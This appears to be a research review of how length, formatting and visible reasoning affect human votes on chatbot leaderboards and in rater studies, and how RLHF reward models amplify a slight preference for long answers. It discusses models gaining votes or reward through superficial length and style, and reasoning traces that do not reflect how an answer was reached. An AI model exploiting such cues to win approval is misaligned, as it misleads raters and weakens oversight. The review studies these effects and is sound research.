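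Different kinds of request need different weights. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the web search ranking would return to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style seemed to affect those votes differently. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

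Scale AI adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Voters on its site favoured longer answers, richer formatting and slower replies. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that slower streaming brought no benefit on compar:IA. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but acknowledges that unmeasured differences between the answers could also explain the link between slower replies and votes.

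In Scale AI's data, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the connection that the site used, and both tended to rank low. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. Adjusting for length and loading time as well moved it back to 9th, so its rank depended heavily on which features Scale AI adjusted for.

### Bold text on compar:IA

The most detailed study of formatting and votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It analysed 137,113 French-language votes on compar:IA, covering 116 models and excluding ties. It measured only the text that was on screen when the visitor voted.

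The table shows how much the odds of winning increase when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The first column of figures comes from analysing each formatting feature separately, and the second from analysing all five together. The third also adjusts for length and language, including readability and variety of vocabulary, and uses the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements.

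| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| List items | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text would win about 54% of the time with a 19% increase in the odds, and about 53% with an 11% increase. The smaller set of votes does not explain the drop from 19% to 11%, because the figure for bold in that set was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language.

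Longer answers had 8.3% higher odds of winning a vote, and answers with more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds, a larger difference than for any formatting feature. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety within 50-word stretches so that long answers would not score lower just because they repeat more words. They caution that technical or specific terms also raise this measure, so voters may have been rewarding more specific answers.

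All these figures account for which model wrote each answer. Without that adjustment, the figure for bold in the full analysis would have been 29.1% instead of 11.0%. Much of the unadjusted link between bold text and winning therefore arises because the models that use a lot of bold are also the ones people tend to prefer.

The link was much weaker in longer conversations. In an analysis of formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single request, but only 7.4% when they voted after two or more. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible structure may matter most when voters have little else to judge by. After several turns, voters have also seen how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But people chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have differed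 in other ways.

The type of task seems to matter too. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning for advice and 26.7% for explanations, but it had no clear benefit for translations, where emphasis has little purpose. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks. The researchers sorted requests with simple keyword rules that they had not validated, and about a third fitted no category. Still, the results fit the idea that voters reward formatting that suits the task, rather than formatting of any kind.

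### Why the features cannot be cleanly separated

The table does not show the effect of adding each feature to an answer. Suppose that bold text and length always rose together, and that one more unit of both raised the log-odds of winning by 0.2. Weights of 0.2 for bold text and 0 for length would then fit the votes just as well as 0 and 0.2, or 0.1 for each.

In real votes, length and formatting overlap only partly, so the weights depend on the exceptions, such as a long plain answer next to a short one with a lot of bold. These are less common than answers that are both long and heavily formatted, and they may be unusual in other ways. Adding a few more of them, or choosing different features, can change the weights considerably. On compar:IA, the figures for headings and lists fell by about 60% when the calculation included the other formatting features.

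The sites also differ in which feature matters most. Length had the largest weight at Chatbot Arena in 2024, and bold text had the largest figure among the formatting features on compar:IA. Part of the difference comes from the method, since Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in counts instead of dividing it by the total. But people may also like long, well-organised answers in general, with no fixed preference for bold over lists or headings. The evidence for this broader preference is much stronger than the evidence for any single feature.

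### RSI Arena

A smaller experiment shows how unstable the weights can be. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model. Visitors at a conference and online then compared the chatbots with each other and with NVIDIA Instruct, a version of the same model trained by its developer, NVIDIA. After this first round, each agent received the comparisons and votes involving its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting.

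The longer answer had 72% of the clear wins in the first round. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Like the raw figure for Anthropic's preference data, these percentages alone do not measure length bias.

Huang and colleagues then estimated the style weights, using relative differences as Arena does. The brackets give 95% intervals.

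| Feature | First round | Second round | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Headings | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

In the first round, lists and bold text seemed to matter, and the result for length could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, length had the largest weight and bold text had none. Voters' tastes probably did not change that much between rounds. The chatbots and questions had changed, and there were only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, so the calculation may have attributed the effect of overlapping features differently.

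The next table gives the ratings of NVIDIA Instruct and five of the ten chatbots, with their ranks among all eleven in brackets. The five chatbots are listed by the model that trained them. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

| Chatbot | First round, raw | First round, adjusted | Second round, raw | Second round, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct | 1,182 (1st) | 1,094 (2nd) | 1,134 (1st) | 1,054 (2nd) |
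| GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 (2nd) | 1,095 (1st) | 1,041 (3rd) | 1,061 (1st) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,064 (3rd) | 1,024 (5th) | 1,001 (6th) | 993 (6th) |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,043 (4th) | 1,038 (3rd) | 1,002 (5th) | 1,008 (5th) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 983 (6th) | 1,002 (6th) | 1,032 (4th) | 1,030 (3rd) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 (11th) | 887 (11th) | 1,053 (2nd) | 1,019 (4th) |

In the second round, NVIDIA Instruct clearly led the raw ratings, but the adjustment put it level with the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra had trained. People preferred NVIDIA Instruct's answers, but whether it deserves first place depends on whether the extra length and formatting made those answers better.

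The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed the most. In the first round its median answer was 61 tokens long, and it came last. After its trainer received the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens. Its raw rating went from 386 points behind NVIDIA Instruct to 81 behind, a gain of 305 points. Adjusting for length and formatting removed a little under half of that gain, leaving 172 points.

The remaining 172 points are hard to interpret. About a fifth of the chatbot's earlier answers were shorter than 150 characters, roughly a sentence or two, and many questions need more than that. The new answers may have been more complete, or the adjustment may have missed part of the effect of length. On exam-style tests, the chatbot closed only another 4% of the gap between the starting model and NVIDIA Instruct.

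Chatbots could also do well without writing longer answers. The chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 to 305 tokens and stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct after adjustment. Another, trained by Step 5 Preview, kept its answers at about the same length and gained 98 points on NVIDIA Instruct.

### Are the adjusted rankings better?

On compar:IA, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live site adjusts its ranking for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, switching that adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

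Anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the stronger model may see these changes as corrections. For better evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests that do not depend on votes. The table gives the correlation between each test and three versions of the compar:IA ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test and the ranking put the models in the same order. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath has advanced mathematics problems and Aider Polyglot has programming tasks.

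| Test | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

On all seven tests, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with the results than the raw ranking. The ranking adjusted for everything did worse than the raw ranking on six of the seven. Each of these differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that adjustment made the ranking worse. But if adjusting for style mainly removed a distortion that hid the models' real ability, agreement should have improved, and there is no sign that it did.

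Huang and colleagues' results are similar. In the first round, the correlation between voters' ratings and progress on exam-style tests was 0.73 before adjustment and 0.72 after. In the second round, adjustment raised it from 0.19 to 0.30, but a difference of that size means little with only ten chatbots.

The researchers could not match GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium with the Epoch index, so that comparison doesn't cover the two most striking changes on the live site. The tests also consist of hard questions with definite answers, whereas visitors ask for advice, explanations and ideas. A ranking could therefore get better at measuring the quality of everyday answers without agreeing more closely with a science exam.

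### When adjustment removes too much

Style control assumes that any preference linked to length or layout should not count. If length or layout makes an answer more useful, the adjustment removes credit the model should get, an error called over-adjustment.

Suppose that voters care only about content, not length. Model A leads model B by 0.5 on the log-odds scale and wins 62% of the votes. Of this lead, 0.3 comes from covering more of each question, which also makes A's answers one standard deviation longer. The other 0.2 comes from better reasoning. If longer answers from other models usually cover more too, the calculation will give length a weight of about 0.3. The adjustment then cuts A's lead to 0.2 and its expected share of the votes to 55%, even though no voter was biased.

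LMSYS acknowledged this problem when it introduced style control. Its example was a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

The adjustment can also remove too little. If models ramble when they are unsure, their longest answers may be worse than their usual ones. The adjustment would then give length too little weight, and a model that pads every answer would keep some of its unearned advantage.

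Layout can be useful in itself. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review that combined 103 studies of learning materials, with 12,201 participants. Headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply the material, and reduced the mental effort they reported. Studying a lesson differs from choosing between two answers, but voters who like headings may like them because they make an answer easier to use.

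On compar:IA, models that used more formatting tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that formatting wins undeserved votes or that better models organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large gap between a model's two positions shows that its rank depends heavily on presentation, but it doesn't show which position is fairer.

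### The same answer in a different layout

An experiment that shows the same words in different layouts could settle how much layout matters, which past votes alone can't. LMSYS cited earlier research suggesting that people may be biased toward "pretty" answers, and in 2024 it planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment, suggesting that voting sites randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the content fixed. If visible structure mainly helps people who have little else to go on, adding or removing it should affect votes more after a single request than after a longer conversation.

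Numbered steps need a separate test, because the compar:IA figures count numbered and bulleted items together and cannot show whether numbering gives an answer an extra advantage. Numbering is also useful in itself, because it makes the order of the steps clear and makes it easy to refer back to one.

Such an experiment should also ask people whether the answer is correct. For example, researchers could write sets of instructions as single paragraphs, then put the same sentences in numbered lists. They would plant an error, such as two steps in the wrong order, in half of the instructions in each layout. If numbering led people to accept more instructions, both right and wrong, it would be working as an effort cue. If it led them to accept fewer of the wrong ones and just as many of the right ones, it would be helping them find mistakes, and a ranking that adjusted for layout would penalise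 a useful feature.

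## Do worked steps and visible reasoning help raters catch wrong answers?

Unlike bold type and headings, worked steps give a rater something to check. Someone who can't solve a problem may still notice a mistake in one step of the solution. But a page of steps also suggests effort, which may reassure a rater who checks none of them. In the most direct test, people who saw a model's reasoning accepted more right answers than people who didn't, and about as many wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones. The groups were small, so neither result is certain.

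### Four kinds of visible reasoning

Visible reasoning can be a worked explanation within the answer, a raw reasoning trace (often with false starts and repeated checks), or a summary of that trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). A model can also write a justification afterwards, when someone gives it a question and a finished answer and asks why the answer is correct.

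Reasoning traces, summaries of them and written justifications do not necessarily show how the model reached its answer. A summary can't be more faithful than the trace it summarizes. Palod and colleagues cite research in which models reached correct answers after nonsensical intermediate text, and other research in which a model's stated reasoning did not match what had determined its answer. In their own experiment, one model answered the questions and another wrote the justifications, so the justifications could not describe how the first model had worked.

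Visible reasoning can still help raters check an answer. A valid proof establishes its result however the author found it, so a rater who can follow every step only needs to check whether the steps are sound. If the rater can't follow them, convincing reasoning can only serve as a sign that the answer is probably right.

### Hard exam questions, with and without the reasoning

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose raw reasoning traces users can read.

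Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and said whether each was correct. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct verdict. There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the problem and the answer, while the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's raw trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- a justification of the answer in up to 250 words
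- an argument for the answer and an argument against it, each up to 250 words

In the table of results, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column is d′, the measure of discrimination that Berger and colleagues used, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | False trust | d′ |
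|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. They were as accurate as the group with arguments for and against. The justification raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. That conclusion fits the justification best and does not fit the trace.

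Other figures in the paper imply slightly different rates, with raters accepting about 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones when they saw only the answer, and about 76% and 55% when they also saw the trace. By these figures, the trace raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 2 points and of right answers by about 15.

The trace still made people more willing to accept answers in general. Response bias (c), which is lower when people accept more readily, fell from −0.18 with the answer alone to −0.39 with the trace, but was −0.19 with arguments for and against. Both displays seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the trace accepted more right answers, while those who saw both arguments accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones.

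These results are uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for the trace's effect would be about 2 to 28 points for right answers and −14 to +14 points for wrong ones. The interval for accuracy would be −2 to +17 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person made eight judgments. The data can't rule out that traces make people accept noticeably more wrong answers, or that they don't improve accuracy at all.

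Palod and colleagues compared every group with the one that saw arguments for and against, so they did not test the trace against the answer alone. Trace readers did not differ reliably from that group in accuracy (p = 0.93) or in how many wrong (p = 0.14) or right (p = 0.07) answers they accepted.

Two of the comparisons for verdicts were significant. People who saw only the answer were less accurate than people who saw both arguments (p = 0.032), and people who saw the one-sided justification accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). In the paper's simpler calculations, however, the intervals for both differences include zero. The difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

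### What false trust measures

False trust tells someone who relies on a rater's approval how often that approval is mistaken:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, although they write in their introduction that traces and justifications increased it.

The false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can also mislead. With the trace, it fell by more than 5 points because people accepted more right answers, although they accepted as many wrong ones as before. The rate also depends on how often the model is wrong. Someone who accepts everything has a rate of 50% when half of the answers are wrong and 10% when one in ten is wrong, without judging any better. Someone who accepts only one answer has a rate of zero if it is right, however many other right answers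 they reject. Reporting the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately avoids these problems.

### Knowing the subject and finding the reasoning helpful

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in each case.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might work it out | Could not solve it |
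|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| For and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best when shown no reasoning, perhaps because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. But there were few such cases, and some of the percentages in that column may be based on as few as 13 judgments.

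Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against to people who are unsure. This fits the middle column, where that display leads the raw trace by only about 2 points. Among people who could not solve the problem, trace readers were slightly more accurate and had slightly lower false trust. These differences are too small to justify choosing one display over the other.

After each verdict, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the justifications, even though these had nothing to do with how R1 had worked, compared with 72.4% of the paired arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw traces.

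When trace readers called the trace helpful, they had accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted 36%, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. These percentages imply that people found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, so finding it helpful was at most a weak sign that the answer was right. They accepted 43 of those 51 wrong answers.

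The traces that people called helpful may not have persuaded them. They answered the question about helpfulness after giving their verdict, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

### Arguments for and against

Before reasoning models were common, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested two-sided explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. The claims were hard to judge without help because they came from a game in which players write statements to fool each other.

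Each of the five groups had 16 people, and each person checked 20 claims. In its explanations, ChatGPT judged whether the claim was true and gave reasons based on passages from Wikipedia. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows the share of participants' decisions that were correct when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
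| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with an explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate with the explanation than with no help. Many said that the explanation had looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

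Explanations for both sides largely removed this problem. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, they raised accuracy by 21 points over the one-sided explanation. When it was right, they lowered accuracy by 14 points. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If p is the share of claims on which it is wrong, the gain equals the loss when

21p = 14(1 − p), so p = 0.4

On these figures, two-sided explanations make people more accurate overall only if the model is wrong at least 40% of the time. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' results, comparing the two-sided arguments with the one-sided justification, gives about 36%. Half of the answers in their experiment were wrong, so the two-sided arguments should do well there. If the model were wrong only 10% of the time, the arguments would probably lead people to reject more extra right answers than extra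 wrong ones. They could still be worth showing where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

The loss might be smaller if people also saw the model's verdict. Si and colleagues showed that verdict with the one-sided explanation but not with the two-sided one, so the two groups differed in more than the number of arguments. Palod and colleagues showed everyone the AI's answer, and when that answer was right, people did only about 6 points worse with the two-sided arguments than with the justification.

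When people who read both sides explained their choices, the most common reason was that one side seemed stronger (41.8%). In 26.9% of reasons, they noticed that the two sides agreed, because ChatGPT sometimes conceded a claim it was supposed to refute. These concessions helped readers, but a more capable model may be able to argue the wrong side without conceding anything. ChatGPT could already invent support for a false claim. When it defended the statement that a baseball manager ranked third for career wins, it repeated the ranking as fact, while its explanation against the statement correctly put the manager fifth.

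An argument against a right answer can also be empty. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the argument against a correct integral lists mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the solution. A reader who understands the mathematics can dismiss such a list, but other readers may see only that there are objections.

### Finding the faulty step

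When Si and colleagues' participants resisted a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave facts that confirmed it. Contradictions were also the easiest errors to notice in an experiment that planted faults in a model's reasoning.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one picture each, with a short description of a social situation. Each person also saw an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied whether the verdict matched the label in the source dataset, which reflects a consensus among annotators.

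Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The table shows how often they reported an error and their average trust on a 7-point scale.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
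| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

People failed to notice a removed step about 60% of the time. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in the ordinary reasoning of six AI models. Readers may have filled in some of the gaps because some steps are too obvious to need stating, but a missing step can also contain the assumption on which the whole conclusion depends.

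The verdict strongly affected how people judged the steps. When the verdict was wrong, they reported more errors in every kind of reasoning, including reasoning the researchers considered sound. Some of these reports may be fair, since steps that lead to a wrong verdict arguably contain a mistake somewhere. But the increase was similar for sound and flawed reasoning, which suggests that disagreeing with the verdict made people more willing to report errors, not better at finding them. Raters need the steps to help them judge the conclusion, but if they judge the steps by whether the conclusion already looks right, they are least likely to report a fault when it does.

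People who noticed a planted fault trusted the system much less (1.99) than people who missed it (3.12). People who missed it gave ratings close to the ratings for sound reasoning. The researchers did not control who noticed the fault, so people who already distrusted AI may have looked harder for faults.

Confident wording led people to report fewer errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning was hedged with words like "might", 47.0% with the original wording, and 40.5% when it used words like "definitely". Agreement and trust hardly changed. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers also reported fewer errors in assertive answers. But the three percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. The averages don't show whether people became worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

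These were moral judgments, and people often have an opinion on those before they read any reasoning. A rater with no opinion about a chemistry answer may rely more on the steps and less on the conclusion.

### Different ways to set out the steps

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a solution. They used GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems in each format, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people had to identify the faulty step or say there was none.

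| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on sound solutions | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Solution chosen by vote among five | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain steps gave the best results on both tests. Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred more structured formats, which led to more false alarms. A plan followed by a solution was the most popular format, but people found little more than half of the errors in it. An explicit plan may make an answer look more careful without making the calculation easier to check.

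However, the mismatch between preference and performance is not large, since 13 people preferred the plan and 11 preferred plain steps. The false alarm percentages fit 2 out of 26 for plain steps and 5 out of 24 for the series of smaller questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The formats also differed in length, wording and detail, and the researchers planted errors in the general knowledge problems for only two of the formats. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is big enough to take seriously, but it may partly reflect where the errors were. The solutions averaged about four steps, and someone who finds a fault in one of four steps might miss it in a trace several pages long. Lim and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted wrong answers, so their results show only which formats make a faulty step easier to find.

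### Raw traces are hard to read

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a study in which 100 people rated the reasoning behind five answers about when events had happened. One group read DeepSeek R1's raw traces. The others read summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short correct solutions generated by an algorithm.

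The raw traces came last on every measure of clarity. On a 5-point scale, people rated them 3.46 for being able to follow each step without confusion, and rated the other kinds of text 4.28 to 4.84. People also found the raw traces more mentally demanding (4.65, compared with 2.31 to 2.92) and more frustrating. But when Bhambri and colleagues trained smaller models on the four kinds of text, the raw traces gave the best results for three of the four models, so developers have little reason to make the traces clearer if their only aim is a better model.

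These ratings measure how easy the text was to read, but readable text may not help people judge the answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the one-sided justification was the most popular and led people to accept the most wrong answers. The raw trace was the least popular, but people who read it judged answers at least as accurately as any other group.

In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to make traces easier to read without shortening them. Their software divides a trace into phases, such as a first attempt and later checks, and summarizes each one. Readers can click on a summary to see the original text. Eighteen people used two versions of this display and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. They described the model's strategy better with the new displays, and 17 of the 18 preferred them.

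None of this affected how well people judged the answers. They gave the correct verdict in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, and in 16 and 17 cases with the new displays. Felder and colleagues attribute these scores to easy questions. In one, someone sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and the reader has to find the total. Anyone can work that out without looking at the trace. People made only one mistake with the raw text, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing that a better display helps. A display that made wrong answers more convincing would have been equally hard to detect, because people who can do the sum themselves will not accept a wrong total.

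Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that most participants couldn't solve. Raters are in a similar position when they judge advanced mathematics, unfamiliar code or specialist advice.

### The amount of reasoning and its content

A reasoning trace may affect raters because they follow some of the argument, or because the trace is long. None of these experiments varies the length of the reasoning while keeping its content the same, so they give only indirect evidence about which matters more.

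Palod and colleagues' trace readers showed no sign of accepting more wrong answers as well as more right ones, as would be expected if people simply took a long trace as a sign of hard work. The sample was too small to exclude a moderate effect, however. People who read arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer answers, right or wrong, than people who read a one-sided justification, even though the two arguments were together allowed up to twice as many words. In that comparison, the text's content must have mattered more than its length.

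With the full trace, people accepted 9 percentage points more of the right answers and 3 points more of the wrong ones than with the summary. This comparison is less useful because the trace was longer and also contained steps and doubts that the summary left out.

Those doubts are one reason why the effects of a trace's length and content are hard to separate. When a model is uncertain, its trace may be longer and contain more reversals. Readers who couldn't follow the mathematics could still have noticed the hesitation and rejected the answer. This might explain how people who said they could not solve a problem still judged answers more accurately with the trace than without it. It would also mean that a long trace can lower acceptance, the opposite of the usual effect of an effort cue. Some participants in Felder and colleagues' study said that repeated self-checks made them doubt the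 model, though most linked their confidence to understanding the reasoning better.

The experiments by Cox and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues also don't show whether worked steps or visible reasoning help raters catch wrong answers. Cox and colleagues showed a "thinking" pane before the advice, but nobody judged whether the advice was correct. Steyvers and colleagues tested longer explanations, but these also contained more detail.

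Researchers could separate the effect of a reasoning trace's length from that of its content by showing some people a readable trace and others a trace of the same length in a language they don't know. If both traces made people accept more answers, length would be acting as an effort cue. If only the readable trace helped people reject wrong answers, the benefit would have to come from its content.

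Shortening a trace is a less clean test. Rechecking made up 65% of the steps in the trace for Felder and colleagues' arithmetic problem and 88% for their reading problem, and several participants remarked that the model had found the answer long before it stopped. Cutting the later checks would leave the solution intact, but some of those checks are evidence. If a model solves a problem by arithmetic and then gets the same result with algebra, a reader has more reason to believe the answer, whereas repeating the same sum adds very little.

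## What does training on such ratings do, and can it be corrected?

RLHF can magnify small preferences among raters, so a slight preference for long answers can become a strong tendency in the model to write them. Researchers have studied length more than any other effort cue in reward models, and developers have several ways to correct for it. These corrections usually make answers shorter, but it is harder to show that they make answers better.

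### How a small preference grows

A reward model gives every answer a score, r. Each item in its training data consists of a request, the answer a rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the following loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here σ gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The calculation doesn't include the rater's reason for preferring an answer, so using any feature that helps predict votes lowers the loss.

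Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 56% of pairs. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would fit these choices best by scoring the longer answer about 0.24 higher, which is log(0.56/0.44).

A preference for length is also easy to learn because it applies to every answer on any subject, whereas a reward model needs knowledge of history to spot a wrong date. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the difference between the two answers' scores in each training pair as reward models went through the data several times. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, a sign that the models had learned little from them. When a model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, even in pairs where the rater had chosen the shorter one. A few easy pairs may therefore have had a disproportionate influence.

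In the next stage, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lamparth and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04. If the original model was equally likely to write a long answer or a short one, and the long one scores 0.24 higher, the odds of a long answer become exp(0.24/0.04), or about 400 to 1, compared with 56 to 44 among the raters. Real training usually stops well before this theoretical limit, but the example shows that the model's final behavior depends on β as well as on the raters.

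In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) removed the penalty altogether on a summarisation task, and the summaries became more than four times as long. In 58% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries from the model trained with the penalty.

### Early evidence from trained models

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on a technical forum, and RLCD contains preferences that a language model generated.

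| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In the WebGPT data, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. For the last row, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, these scored hardly any better after training, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The share of the gain that did not come from length was higher on Stack, perhaps because answers there were already close to the maximum length.

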